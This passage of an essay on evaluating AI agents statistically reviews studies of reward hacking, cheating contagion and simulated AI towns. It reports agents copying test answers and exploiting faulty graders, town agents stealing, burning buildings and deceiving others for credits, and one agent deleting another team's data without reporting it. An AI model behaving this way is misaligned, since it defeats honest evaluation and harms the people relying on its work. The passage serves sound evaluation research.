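The strength of the influence depends on the model and the situation. With an accepted cheat in view, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record was empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. All the experiments used programming problems with a faulty test, so they show that contagion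 can be strong but don't measure its strength in a simulated town or shop.

Suppose ten agents with those rates share a record, so that each has a 4 percent chance of cheating until it sees an accepted cheat and a 94 percent chance afterwards. The chance that at least one cheats in the first round is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34 percent. In the second round, nearly all the agents cheat in about a third of worlds, and few do in the rest. The average cheating rate over many worlds is 34 percent, but almost no single world would show a rate near that. The correlation between agents in the second round is 0.8, so the ten agents provide only as much information about the average rate as 1.2 independent agents would.

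Vaid's largest experiment placed agents in 12 networks of 256, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Cheating reached 34 percent of agents in networks with randomly shuffled links and 26 percent in networks where neighbours were also linked to one another. If agents were independent, about 250 in each group would be enough to make that 8-point difference significant, and the networks contained 2,292 agents besides the planted ones. But Vaid says the design had little power to detect the difference. The likely reason is that all agents in a network share one arrangement of links, and there were only 12 networks.

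### Five towns of ten agents

The company Emergence AI compared models by letting each run a small society. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents and planned to run for 15 days. Four of the towns each used a single model for all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town had two agents on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Gemini and three on Grok. Every town had the same ten characters, starting resources, rules and set of more than 120 tools.

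The agents needed credits to restore their energy, and died if it ran out. They could earn credits by presenting their achievements to the other agents, who voted on who deserved the credits. They could also pass laws. They were able to punch, steal and burn down buildings, although the rules forbade it. The crime totals in this table come from Emergence AI's web page, *Emergence World*.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
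|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |
| Grok | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 |

The paper's breakdown of crimes in the mixed town adds up to 237 instead of 352. The paper also gives two different counts of arsons by an agent named Flora, 28 and 56. Someone would have to recount the crimes from the released logs to find the right figures.

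Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times but report one representative run of each. They say the numbers varied between runs but the broad pattern in each town did not. They make no statistical claims about how the models rank, and they note that they chose cheaper versions of the models instead of each company's best.

The repeated runs are worth more as evidence than the 50 agents. If the agents were independent, ten survivors out of ten in Claude's town and none out of ten in Grok's would have a p-value of about 1 in 92,000. But Emergence AI assigned models to whole towns. With one town per model, swapping the two labels gives an equally extreme difference, so the p-value is 1. Suppose instead that someone ran n towns with each model, and every Claude town ended with more survivors than every Grok town. If the model made no difference, the chance of such a clean split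 in either direction would be

p = 2 / C(2n, n)

That is 0.10 for three towns per model and 0.029 for four. Four towns per model would be enough for a single planned comparison, and five would be enough if that comparison were one of six.

Akkil and colleagues may already have that many runs, but they give neither the number nor the separate results. The broad patterns are also hard to check, because they are labels the researchers themselves assigned. They classify GPT-5-mini's town, where all ten agents had died, as "dysfunction without governance", a category they define as including only towns with an intact population.

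### How the news presented the towns

Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reported in Fortune that the company had run five simulations. The headline called Claude "the safest". The article omits the repeated runs and the fact that the figures came from one representative run of each configuration, although the company's page states this just before giving the figures. IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days* makes a causal claim in its title. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* describes the models as "inclined to commit crimes", which presents a record of events as a tendency.

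Emergence AI itself wrote that Claude had shown the strongest social stability, which gave the reporters some encouragement to use the word "safest". Emergence AI's description fairly describes Claude's town in the published run, but "safest" is harder to defend. The paper's audit of false statements confirmed 18 deceptions there, more than in any other town, mostly by agents that begged for credits while still holding some. Even that number exaggerates how many separate decisions the agents made, because the audit counts a plea sent to five neighbours as five deceptions. The 29 statements originally flagged in Claude's town belonged to about six episodes.

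Gizmodo was more careful with the crime totals and noted that Gemini's town had lasted 15 days and Grok's only four. Dividing each total by the number of days gives about 46 crimes a day in both towns.

### Whether the model explains the crimes

The paper's definition of its crime measure contradicts its caveat against causal claims about the models. According to the definition, a high count under identical rules shows that the tendency comes from the model, not the environment. This claim has some merit, because the model was the only thing Emergence AI deliberately changed between towns. If the unreported runs agree with the published ones, changing the model in all ten agents probably affected what happened to the town.

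But that change also gives every agent nine different neighbours. In Grok's town, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, who punched back at once. Little more than an hour later, Flora stole from Anchor, who answered with a threat. A crime total includes this kind of retaliation along with whatever started it. If each crime provokes r further crimes on average, and r is below 1, then s unprovoked crimes lead to a total of

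s / (1 − r)

If each crime provokes r more crimes on average, ten unprovoked crimes lead to a total of 20 when r is 0.5 and 100 when r is 0.9. Two models that commit unprovoked crimes equally often could therefore have crime totals that differ by a factor of five.

The mixed town shows that the totals do not measure a fixed property of each model. This table gives the percentage of agents' actions that broke the rules:

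| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it, and suggest that peaceful neighbours restrained the Grok agents. That may be right, but the roles also differed, since Grok played all ten characters in its own town and only three in the mixed one. Comparing those same three characters in both towns would be fairer, and the released logs should make this possible.

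The three Gemini agents in the mixed town ran the same model but committed 114, 102 and 3 violations. Each had a different role, which could explain the difference, as could the neighbours it met or luck. The paper argues that violations depend on the model rather than the role, because the character Kade broke the rules in 0.07 percent of its actions on Claude and 3.6 percent on Grok. But the Claude Kade lived in the mixed town and the Grok Kade lived among nine other Grok agents, so its neighbours changed along with its model.

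The evidence that badly behaved neighbors changed Claude's behavior is weaker. It consists of three acts by Kade, which threatened Flora once and stole from it twice after Flora burned Kade's home. Kade mentioned the fires in its threat, so retaliation is the obvious explanation. In Claude's own town, Kade took 1,826 actions without a violation. If its actions were independent and it committed violations at its mixed-town rate of 3 in 4,122, it would still have a 26 percent chance of committing none in that many actions.

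The study therefore supports the claim that towns full of different models can develop very differently under the same rules. It also shows that a Claude agent can steal and that Gemini agents can burn down buildings. It does not give a crime rate that we could expect from a model if its neighbours were different.

### Fourteen rivals in one world

Another way to compare models is to put them all in the same world. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released 14 agents into a newly created survival game, each with a different model and one character to control. For seven hours the agents had to find food, make equipment, build shelters and fight. They all entered at the same moment and used Claude Code as their harness, with the same prompt and tools.

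This design rules out some explanations for a difference in scores, such as a head start, an easier version of the world or better tools. It cannot separate a model's skill from luck in a single run or from its fit with the harness, Claude Code. The three highest scores all went to models from Anthropic, which develops Claude Code.

Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 48.7 points and Claude Opus 5 second with 47.6. Opus 5.5 defeated two bosses and built nothing, while Opus 5 completed a house and defeated no bosses. Their order depends on how the total weights survival, combat, building and crafting. If all four counted equally, Opus 5 would come first with 57 points and Opus 5.5 would fall to sixth with 44. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent building a house has less time for dungeons, so the same agent might specialise differently in another run. They say confidence intervals still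 require repeated runs.

The agents had little deliberate contact. They completed one trade, two pieces of cloth for one of wood, and twice formed a pair for a dungeon expedition, but neither pair entered a dungeon together. Lin and colleagues say that their findings mainly describe individual progress, which suggests that the agents' scores depended on one another less than the fates of agents in Grok's town did. But an agent could also have affected a rival by taking nearby materials first, and one world cannot show what each agent would have scored alone. The agents' effects on one another probably don't explain the 30-point gap between first and last place, but they could easily explain the one-point gap between first and second.

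### Repeating worlds instead of adding agents

If the evaluator isn't studying how agents interact, the simplest remedy is to give each agent its own copy of the world, as the shop did. The 14 agents in ASIWorld could each play alone. But companies also deploy agents alongside other agents, and solo runs would miss the trading, theft and imitation that happen between them. To study those, evaluators have to rerun the whole world repeatedly, each time with fresh agents with empty memories.

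Repeating the same line-up would keep each model tied to the same role or starting position. In the shared stockroom, whoever serves first has the most stock. The shop could rotate the order over four days:

| Day | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each agent takes every position once and directly follows each of the others exactly once, so no agent always comes after the one that empties the shelves. The mixed town has ten roles, so a full rotation there would take ten runs.

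Evaluators should also run towns that mix models, with one Claude agent among nine Grok agents in some and one Grok agent among nine Claude agents in others. If the lone Grok agent stayed peaceful, that would suggest that much of the violence in Grok's town came from the agents provoking one another. Evaluators should change the lone agent's role from run to run.

Each world should contribute one number to the comparison. For A and B in the stockroom, that number is B's score minus A's for the day. Four days give four differences, and the error bar comes from the spread of those four, however many customers the agents served. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. They ran each condition 30 times and treated each run as one observation.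 Changing only the layout of a character description, such as from prose to a table, shifted cooperation by up to 76 percentage points for one model and by 1 point for another. Evaluators should therefore reword or reformat the descriptions in some of the repeated worlds. Otherwise, even a precise result may reflect a quirk of the prompt.

Thirty runs is a common choice. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) also used 30, each covering 30 days on a simulated web forum. In *When is Enough Enough?*, Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026) advise starting with at least 30 and adding more until the variance divided by the mean changes by less than a threshold chosen in advance. Their rule suits simulations that are cheap to repeat, but running thirty 15-day towns for every model would be expensive. The earlier calculation shows that four or five can be enough when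 one model's towns always survive and another's always collapse.

Distinguishing agents with close scores takes far more worlds. If the gap between the top two agents in ASIWorld had a standard deviation of 5 points from world to world (an invented figure), confirming a true lead of 1.1 points with 80 percent power would take about 160 worlds.

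## Testing whether behaviour carries over to another environment

Even 160 copies of one survival world would show only how the agents behave in that world. The same limit applies to behaviour seen in the shop. Suppose 12 of the shop's 40 customers asked for something the policy forbids, and agent A ended six of those conversations without checking the order or explaining the refusal. A might act differently in another shop, so these conversations aren't enough to call it dismissive. A behaviour can depend on details that hardly affect an agent's score, so whether it carries over needs its own test.

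### What a rate of behaviour depends on

A may go silent because the model tends to stop early, or because the supplier instructed it to end a conversation once the policy rules out a request. The old scoring code gave credit for silence, so the supplier may have had no incentive to correct the habit. A may also lack a tool for passing a customer to a human. The other agents in a world also affect behaviour. Grok's agents, for example, broke far fewer rules in the mixed town than in their own. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so a rate measured in an obvious test may not hold in ordinary work.

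The actions an environment allows are easy to overlook, because a results table looks the same whether an agent avoided a behaviour or could not perform it. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* audited the harness it had used for GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. It found many cases in which an agent had gone straight to a website with a copy of the answers, and it blocked the common sites. An agent that no longer looks up answers in the repaired harness may be just as ready to do so elsewhere.

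A claim that a behaviour carries over can fail in three ways, and each takes different evidence to establish:

| What fails | What happens in the new environment | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The behaviour disappears | Enough attempts without it to put a low upper bound on its rate |
| Rate | It becomes more or less common | Repeated attempts in both environments |
| Order | The agents change places when ranked by rate | Repeated attempts by every agent in both environments |

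A simple model connects the three. Let p be the rate at which an agent shows the behaviour, and write its log-odds as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = m + e + i

Here m is the agent's general inclination, e is the environment's effect on all agents, and i is this agent's particular reaction to this environment. Suppose agent A shows the behaviour in 50 percent of attempts and agent B in 20 percent, and a new environment lowers both agents' log-odds by 3. A's rate falls to 4.7 percent and B's to 1.2 percent. A still ranks higher, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 3.5. In 40 attempts, B has a 61 percent chance of never showing the behaviour, so an evaluator could conclude that the behaviour had disappeared. Only a difference in i can reverse the order, and one run in one environment cannot separate i from m.

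### Changing the pressure, the instructions or the machine

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether pressure from a user leads coding agents to cheat. In each of 34 tasks, the agent improves a machine-learning program, such as one that predicts house prices. The agent's workspace includes a file of test cases with the answers. After each round, a message from the user reports the program's score on that file and asks for a better one, for up to 30 rounds. Copying the answers or training on them raises this public score but not the score on a second, hidden file.

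Thirteen agents attempted every task three times. A language model classified 403 of the 1,326 runs as exploitative, including at least one on every task. The paper's conclusion gives 462, but 403 fits the rates it reports for each model family better. GPT-5.4 exploited the answers in 97.1 percent of its runs and Llama 3.3 70B in none. GPT-5.4's behaviour therefore carried over almost completely between tables, text and images, but the opportunity to exploit the answers and the pressure on the agents were the same in every task.

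On three of the tasks, the researchers varied the user's tone and ran four agents once per task, which gives 12 runs for each tone:

| User's tone | Runs with exploitation by round 5 | Average round of first exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 3 | 19.7 |
| Pressing | 7 | 8.2 |
| Demanding | 9 | 4.1 |
| Abusive | 5 | 12.2 |

Exploitation came much earlier with a demanding user than with a friendly one, but twelve runs is a small sample. In the paired test used earlier for the shop, the difference between three and nine runs has a p-value between 0.03 and 0.15, depending on how many of the three are also among the nine. The apparent recovery under abuse is a difference of four runs, which is too small to be significant in that test.

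The effect of instructions is much clearer. With the default prompt and the demanding user, all 12 runs were exploitative at some point. A reminder that the answers belonged to a test set reduced this to nine, and an explicit ban on using them reduced it to one (p ≈ 0.001). The reminder could be read narrowly. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the answers but then copied them directly into its submission, which got a perfect public score of 1.00 and a hidden score of 0.01.

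These four agents always exploited the answers with the default prompt and almost never did with the ban, so testing them with only one prompt would not have shown how they behaved with the other. Reported rates also depend on how cheating is defined and detected. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule, so some of the runs with the default prompt might not qualify. UK AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor misses some cases. The judge that Chen and colleagues used missed 15 exploitative rounds and raised two false alarms among 214 rounds that people had also labelled.

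Test designers can see the instructions and pressure in a test, but they may overlook the influence of the computer it runs on. Harnesses usually tell the model which operating system and folder it is working in. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test that gave four models the same prompts on Linux and on Windows. Several chose Python or Node.js on Linux but .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, on Windows. One model switched completely from Python to .NET.

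File paths had similar effects. One of Microsoft's tests was meant to measure which cloud provider an agent picks when the prompt leaves the choice open, and the agent picked Microsoft's Azure. But the user account was called "azureuser", so that word appeared in every file path, and the testers could not tell whether the agent preferred Azure or was influenced by the name. In folders with names such as "poc" (proof of concept) or "demo", agents skipped login checks that they would otherwise include, so carelessness in one folder may not carry over to another.

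Microsoft does not report rates or the number of runs, and identical runs can differ, so chance could account for some of these changes. Still, the explanation is plausible because the model reads the path repeatedly during a run. Microsoft also reports that a sufficiently specific prompt overrides such hints, which suggests that the hints matter most when the instructions leave a choice open.

### Games built to bring a behaviour out

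Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026), in *Fig*, used language models to build or modify text games so that a chosen behaviour would be useful but not necessary, whereas most evaluators wait for a behaviour to appear. Five models played each of the 204 resulting scenarios three times. In 20 of the 28 exploitation scenarios, at least one model tried to gain an advantage from a loophole or an unenforced rule. The average rate of such attempts was 30.3 percent of plays.

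Finding no attempts in a remaining scenario is weak evidence that agents never make them there. If none of a scenario's 15 plays contains an attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 18 percent, by the upper bound given earlier.

One of the games is an auction in which a player has 100 coins to bid on three items. The original version adds up the bids and rejects 70, 70 and 0 because they total 140. The modified version checks each bid against the 100 coins separately, so it accepts them. Players attempted exploitation in 2 of 15 plays of the original version and 13 of 15 plays of the modified one. The loophole is the obvious reason, but the modified version also told players how the altered rules worked and replaced a language-model opponent with a scripted one. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison measures the combined effect of these changes.

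A cleaner comparison changed only the players' general instructions. The standard prompt told them to play to win, and the alternative also encouraged them to explore how the game really works and use any advantage they found. Across six behaviours, the average rate of attempts rose from 47.3 to 57.1 percent. Exploitation rose by 14.1 percentage points, while cooperation fell by 2.3. The average gap between two models stayed at about 10 points, so the new prompt changed how often the models attempted these behaviours without clearly changing how much they differed.

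Gu and colleagues also tested directly whether behaviour in some games predicts behaviour in others. They held back 16 games, forecast the chance of an attempt in each, and scored the forecasts by average squared error. Using each behaviour's average rate in the other games as the forecast gave an error of 0.2139. Accounting for the model and its prompt did not improve on this, with an error of 0.2141. A language model that read the game's rules and 16 examples did slightly better, at 0.1965, but the interval around that figure, 0.150 to 0.246, includes both of the other errors.

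Sixteen games and five models are too few to conclude that the choice of model never matters. Averaged over many scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted betrayal 34.8 points more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But a model's record in other games was little help in predicting its behaviour in an unfamiliar one. Gu and colleagues write that their profiles of the models "do not rank general performance or safety".

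### Ranking models by how often they cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a ranking of 20 models that gives the share of runs in which each one cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments and each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

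| Model | Average cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large gaps in this table are much firmer than the small ones. By the earlier calculation, adapted to two rates p₁ and p₂, 80 percent power requires roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

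independent runs of each model. Separating Claude Fable 5.2 from Grok 4.7 takes about 11, and separating it from GPT-6.2 Astra takes about 340.

Using 25 scenarios is clearly better than using one, but an average across them may not show how the cheating is distributed. A rate of 4 percent could mean that a model cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario, or that it always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, the average would be badly misleading for a company whose work resembles that one scenario.

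Cheating is sometimes concentrated in a few environments. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a benchmark still in development. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated close to 0 percent of the time in almost every environment, and two environments accounted for most of its average of about 10 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, which ties with it on Gray Swan's tracker, averaged about 30 percent. On a separate programming task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 did cheat, and to peralice it seemed about as likely as Opus 5.5 to exploit weak graders. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that the size of the gap between the two models depends on the environment.

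The ranking of models also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. The seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's test all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists two Google models among the most resistant in Gray Swan's test of whether planted instructions can take over a model. Attacks succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon.

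### One agent's reliability on two benchmarks

Consistency and confidence are tendencies too, and they also vary from one environment to another. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on 165 GAIA questions and 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, with five runs of each. They measured how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task as

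consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of its runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Other measures cover how well an agent copes with reworded instructions and broken tools, and whether its stated confidence matches its results.

Princeton's *Key Findings* reports that the same agent's scores on these measures differ substantially between the two benchmarks. For example, newer models are generally better than older ones at giving higher confidence to the tasks they solve than to the tasks they fail on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models are worse. Overall reliability has improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

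Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the more structured tasks in τ-bench may make consistent behaviour easier. But they also used a different harness for each benchmark, which may have affected consistency too. Scoring errors can also distort a model's profile. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors. On the full set, the models looked more overconfident, since an agent that correctly solves a task and says so appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

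### Tendencies that do carry over

Some tendencies carry over better. For example, Claude models' stated confidence matched their success rates relatively well on both of Princeton's benchmarks, even though the tasks and harnesses differed.

Training experiments provide stronger evidence, because researchers deliberately change a tendency and then test for it in another environment. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models' rate of successful cheating on tasks with serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent after further training on tasks where a shortcut does minor harm. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate from 23 to 50 percent on tasks where the model had to evade oversight.

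These results support, but don't prove, Gray Swan's argument that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about higher stakes (quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). All the training and test tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the models may have learned to recognise a familiar kind of opportunity to cheat. Only tests on a company's real projects can show whether a low rate on the tracker predicts honest work on them.

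Good behaviour can also fail to carry over to another environment. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on cases resembling a test of misbehaviour. Scores on that test improved, but results in separate audits did not. Training the models on a rather different task, advising people who faced ethical dilemmas, reduced the models' own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training on principles therefore generalised better than training on cases resembling the test.

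Behaviour seems more likely to carry over when the new situation presents the same kind of opportunity, without a new rule or a different kind of pressure. GPT-5.4's exploitation met this condition on all 34 tasks, and an explicit ban removed it. Behaviour also seems more likely to carry over when it comes from something broader than the test, such as training on principles, than when it comes from the current conversation. In Vaid's experiments, most of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat disappeared when a fresh agent took over. The trajectory of a single run can show what an agent had just read, but not what its training contained or what it would do under another rule.

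### Finding out why agent A goes silent

To find out whether A will also refuse silently in another shop, the evaluators should first write down one suspected cause and what they expect to see if it is right. Suppose A's instructions include the line "End the conversation if the policy forbids the request." If that line is causing the silent refusals, deleting it should stop most of them.

The shop then reruns the forbidden requests with and without the line and changes nothing else. It needs fresh runs of both versions because it noticed the habit when A went silent unusually often, and repeating the original setup unchanged might well produce fewer than six silent refusals. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 50 to 10 percent takes about 17 conversations with each version, and detecting a fall from 50 to 40 percent takes about 385 with each. The real numbers are somewhat higher,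 since repeated conversations with the same 12 customers are not fully independent.

As a second test, the shop can add the line to B's instructions. If B also goes silent, the line can produce the behaviour in another agent. If deleting the line makes no difference to A, the shop puts it back and tests another possible cause, perhaps by giving A a tool for transferring customers to a human. Changing both at once would leave it unclear which change mattered, as in the auction game, where the rules, the information and the opponent all changed together.

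Changing one feature at a time can miss features that matter only in combination. Someone who tested Microsoft's folder names with a very specific prompt might find no effect and wrongly dismiss them. If the shop suspects that two features interact, it should test all four combinations. The length of the job may also matter, because an agent that follows every rule in a short task may start cutting corners in a long one. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes both single tasks and chains of tasks, so a tester can vary the length. The shortcuts available in these tasks include skipping a check and tampering with the functions that evaluate the work.

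All the shop's variants still share its own customers, wording and database, so the last step is to try an environment that someone else built. τ-bench's airline environment would suit this test because some of its customers ask for refunds that the policy forbids. The shop should decide beforehand what counts as a silent refusal, then run all four agents there, including A with and without the suspect line. If A goes silent only with the line, the explanation holds in both environments. If A goes silent without it, the model or some other part of A's configuration is probably involved too. If A never goes silent in 40 independent forbidden requests, its rate of silent refusals there could still be as high as 7 percent.

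## Writing up the run and planning the next one

The shop can report its run without waiting for further tests, as long as it claims no more than the run contains. A results paragraph could read:

The shop ran four customer-service agents once each on the same 40 tasks. Each agent has its own model and harness, so the scores measure the two together. The original scoring code credited A with 26 tasks, B with 23, C with 22 and D with 15. Nine of those credits were wrong. In eight conversations (six by A, two by C), the agent stopped without checking the order or explaining its refusal, and in one, B failed to make the exchange the customer wanted. The corrected totals are 22 for B, 20 each for A and C, and 15 for D. B leads A by 5 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval for similar tasks in this shop runs from −12 to +22 points, so the run does not settle the order of the four agents.

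The interval assumes that, after correction, B alone solved seven tasks and A alone solved five, so the difference between their scores has a standard error of 8.6 points. The interval doesn't cover other shops. The paragraph includes the old scores so that readers of the first table can see what changed.

### Wording that the run supports

| Unsupported | Supported |
|---|---|
| A is the most capable model. | The scoring code credited A with doing nothing on six tasks. After correction, the order of A and B reversed. |
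| B is better than A. | B solved 22 of the 40 tasks and A solved 20, in one run each. |
| A and C are equally good. | A and C each solved 20 tasks, and the run cannot tell which would do better on others. |
| B can't handle exchanges. | In one conversation, the exchange tool returned an error, and B apologised and stopped. |
| A is dismissive of customers. | A ended 6 of 12 conversations about forbidden requests without an explanation. |

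Most of the unsupported sentences describe what an agent is like, in the present tense, while most of the supported ones give a count, in the past tense. The sentence about B's failed exchange needs no error bar, but the report should cite the trajectory it comes from.

Finding no significant difference between A and C does not show that they are equal, even though calling them equal sounds cautious. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, compared 34 agent runs on 48 software tasks and found no significant difference in 40.1 percent of the pairs. The 90 percent interval was narrow enough to rule out a gap of more than 10 points in only 4.8 percent of all pairs, so calling the pairs with no significant difference equal would usually have been a guess.

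### What others need to check the report

| Item | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Configurations and versions | Model, harness, prompts, tools, reasoning setting and limits for each agent, with dates |
| Independent runs | One per agent, with one attempt at each task |
| Share of attempts graded | 160 of 160 |
| How the shop chose the run it shows | It was the only run |
| Excluded runs | None |
| Scoring code | Both versions, with the nine changed verdicts |
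| Trajectories | All 160, with customers' details removed |

The report should list the model settings because they don't affect all models alike. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models at three levels of reasoning effort on 161 tasks and measured the share of tasks each model completed in all three attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose 23.6 points from the lowest level to the highest, while GPT-5.4's scores varied by at most 3.7 points. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises recording when the evaluation took place if the provider offers no fixed model version.

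Leaving out the number of runs can make a score look stable. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists an entry for Claude Fable 5 with a success rate of 86.0 percent and a standard deviation of 0.0. The leaderboard also lists only one run for that entry, so the zero does not measure how much the score varies between runs.

A write-up should state how many records were excluded or are missing, and why. For example, in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) released more than 9,000 rows of results for small coding agents and disclosed that the rows for one group of 30 attempts were lost.

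Few benchmarks meet such standards. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten against a checklist that includes 13 reporting criteria. None met all the reporting criteria that applied to it, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

### Choosing which run to show

If the shop had run each agent several times, it might want to show one run in detail. Picking the most striking one would bias the report even if every number in it were correct. When scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the agent's true mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above. If the standard deviation between runs is 5.3 points, the figure borrowed earlier, showing the best of five runs raises an agent's reported score by about 6 points on average, and showing the best of ten raises it by about 8. Both increases are larger than B's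 lead over A.

The same bias arises when someone tries many versions of an agent and reports the winner. Nguyen's experiments measured it. In three rounds, Nguyen tested several modified versions of a coding agent on 48 tasks, picked the version with the most successes, and compared it with the original on new tasks:

| Round | Versions tried | Winner's lead at selection | Lead on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
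| 1 | 5 | +6.2 points | −0.35 points |
| 2 | 2 | +1.0 points | −0.39 points |
| 3 | 2 | +5.2 points | +4.10 points |

Nguyen estimates that the best of five versions would lead the original by 2.4 points on average even if none of them were any better. Two of the three leads disappeared on new tasks, but most of the third remained, so a lead found by picking the best version can be real but needs a new test to confirm it.

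A single task can also produce a striking result. One of Jarmak's configurations led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, helped by a lead of 0.300 on one task, where the other configuration had one unusually bad attempt. Over three further runs of each configuration, the overall lead shrank to 0.0035 and the lead on that task to zero.

Choosing tasks after seeing the results does even more damage. In Nguyen's simulations, a useless change passed a strict test less than 2 percent of the time, but it passed 32 to 41 percent of the time when the evaluator could drop the worst tasks afterward.

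The shop should therefore decide how it will choose which run to show before running anything, for example by picking the run with the median score, and print the scores of all the other runs beside it. In a shared world with several outcomes, it also has to specify which outcome the median is for, since a town with a typical number of survivors may have an unusual number of crimes. A striking trajectory can still serve as an example if the shop reports how many others it searched to find it.

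### Presenting an order that the data do not settle

*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026), a service for comparing agents that operate computers, gives each agent a range of places on its leaderboard instead of one exact place. People submit tasks, two agents carry out each task at the same time on identical desktops, and someone who doesn't know which agent is which chooses the better result. A statistical model turns these choices into ratings. To find the ranges, *CoArena* draws a rating for each agent at random from a bell curve as wide as that agent's uncertainty, sorts the agents by these ratings, and repeats this many times. The leaderboard shows the range of places left after cutting at most 2.5 percent of the draws from each end.

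The demonstration uses five imaginary agents and 211 imaginary votes. The top agent comes first in 97.3 percent of draws, but its rank is shown as "1 to 2" because the remaining 2.7 percent is just over the cut-off. The runner-up's rank is shown as "1 to 3". An agent with seven comparisons appears at the bottom without a rating, because the leaderboard rates only agents with at least 30 comparisons.

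Thirty games is a low threshold. If two agents had played 30 games, all against each other, the 95 percent interval for the gap between their ratings would be at least 124 points either way, by a formula in the same paper. An agent rated 124 points above another wins about two thirds of their games. The threshold excludes only the least reliable ratings, so the printed ranges are needed to show the uncertainty in the rest.

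The same procedure works for the shop's corrected scores, using the usual standard error for each:

| Agent | Score | Range of rank | First place in |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 55.0% | 1 to 4 | 52% of draws |
| A | 50.0% | 1 to 4 | 23% |
| C | 50.0% | 1 to 4 | 23% |
| D | 37.5% | 2 to 4 | 1% |

These ranges are somewhat too wide because the calculation ignores that all four agents attempted the same tasks. A paired test doesn't separate the agents either. The widest gap is B's seven-task lead over D. Even if D solved no task that B failed, the p-value would be 0.016, and correcting for six comparisons would raise it to 0.09. All four agents therefore belong in one tier.

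Even a single tier can help a buyer. In Srinivasan and Menzies's data, the most accurate run cost $170.78. Another cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer of the 48 tasks, which was not a significant difference in accuracy. Placing both agents in one tier, rather than ranking the cheaper one several places lower, shows a buyer that it is worth testing again before paying five times as much.

### Spending 400 more attempts

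Suppose the shop can pay for 400 more attempts. The best way to spend them depends on what it wants to find out.

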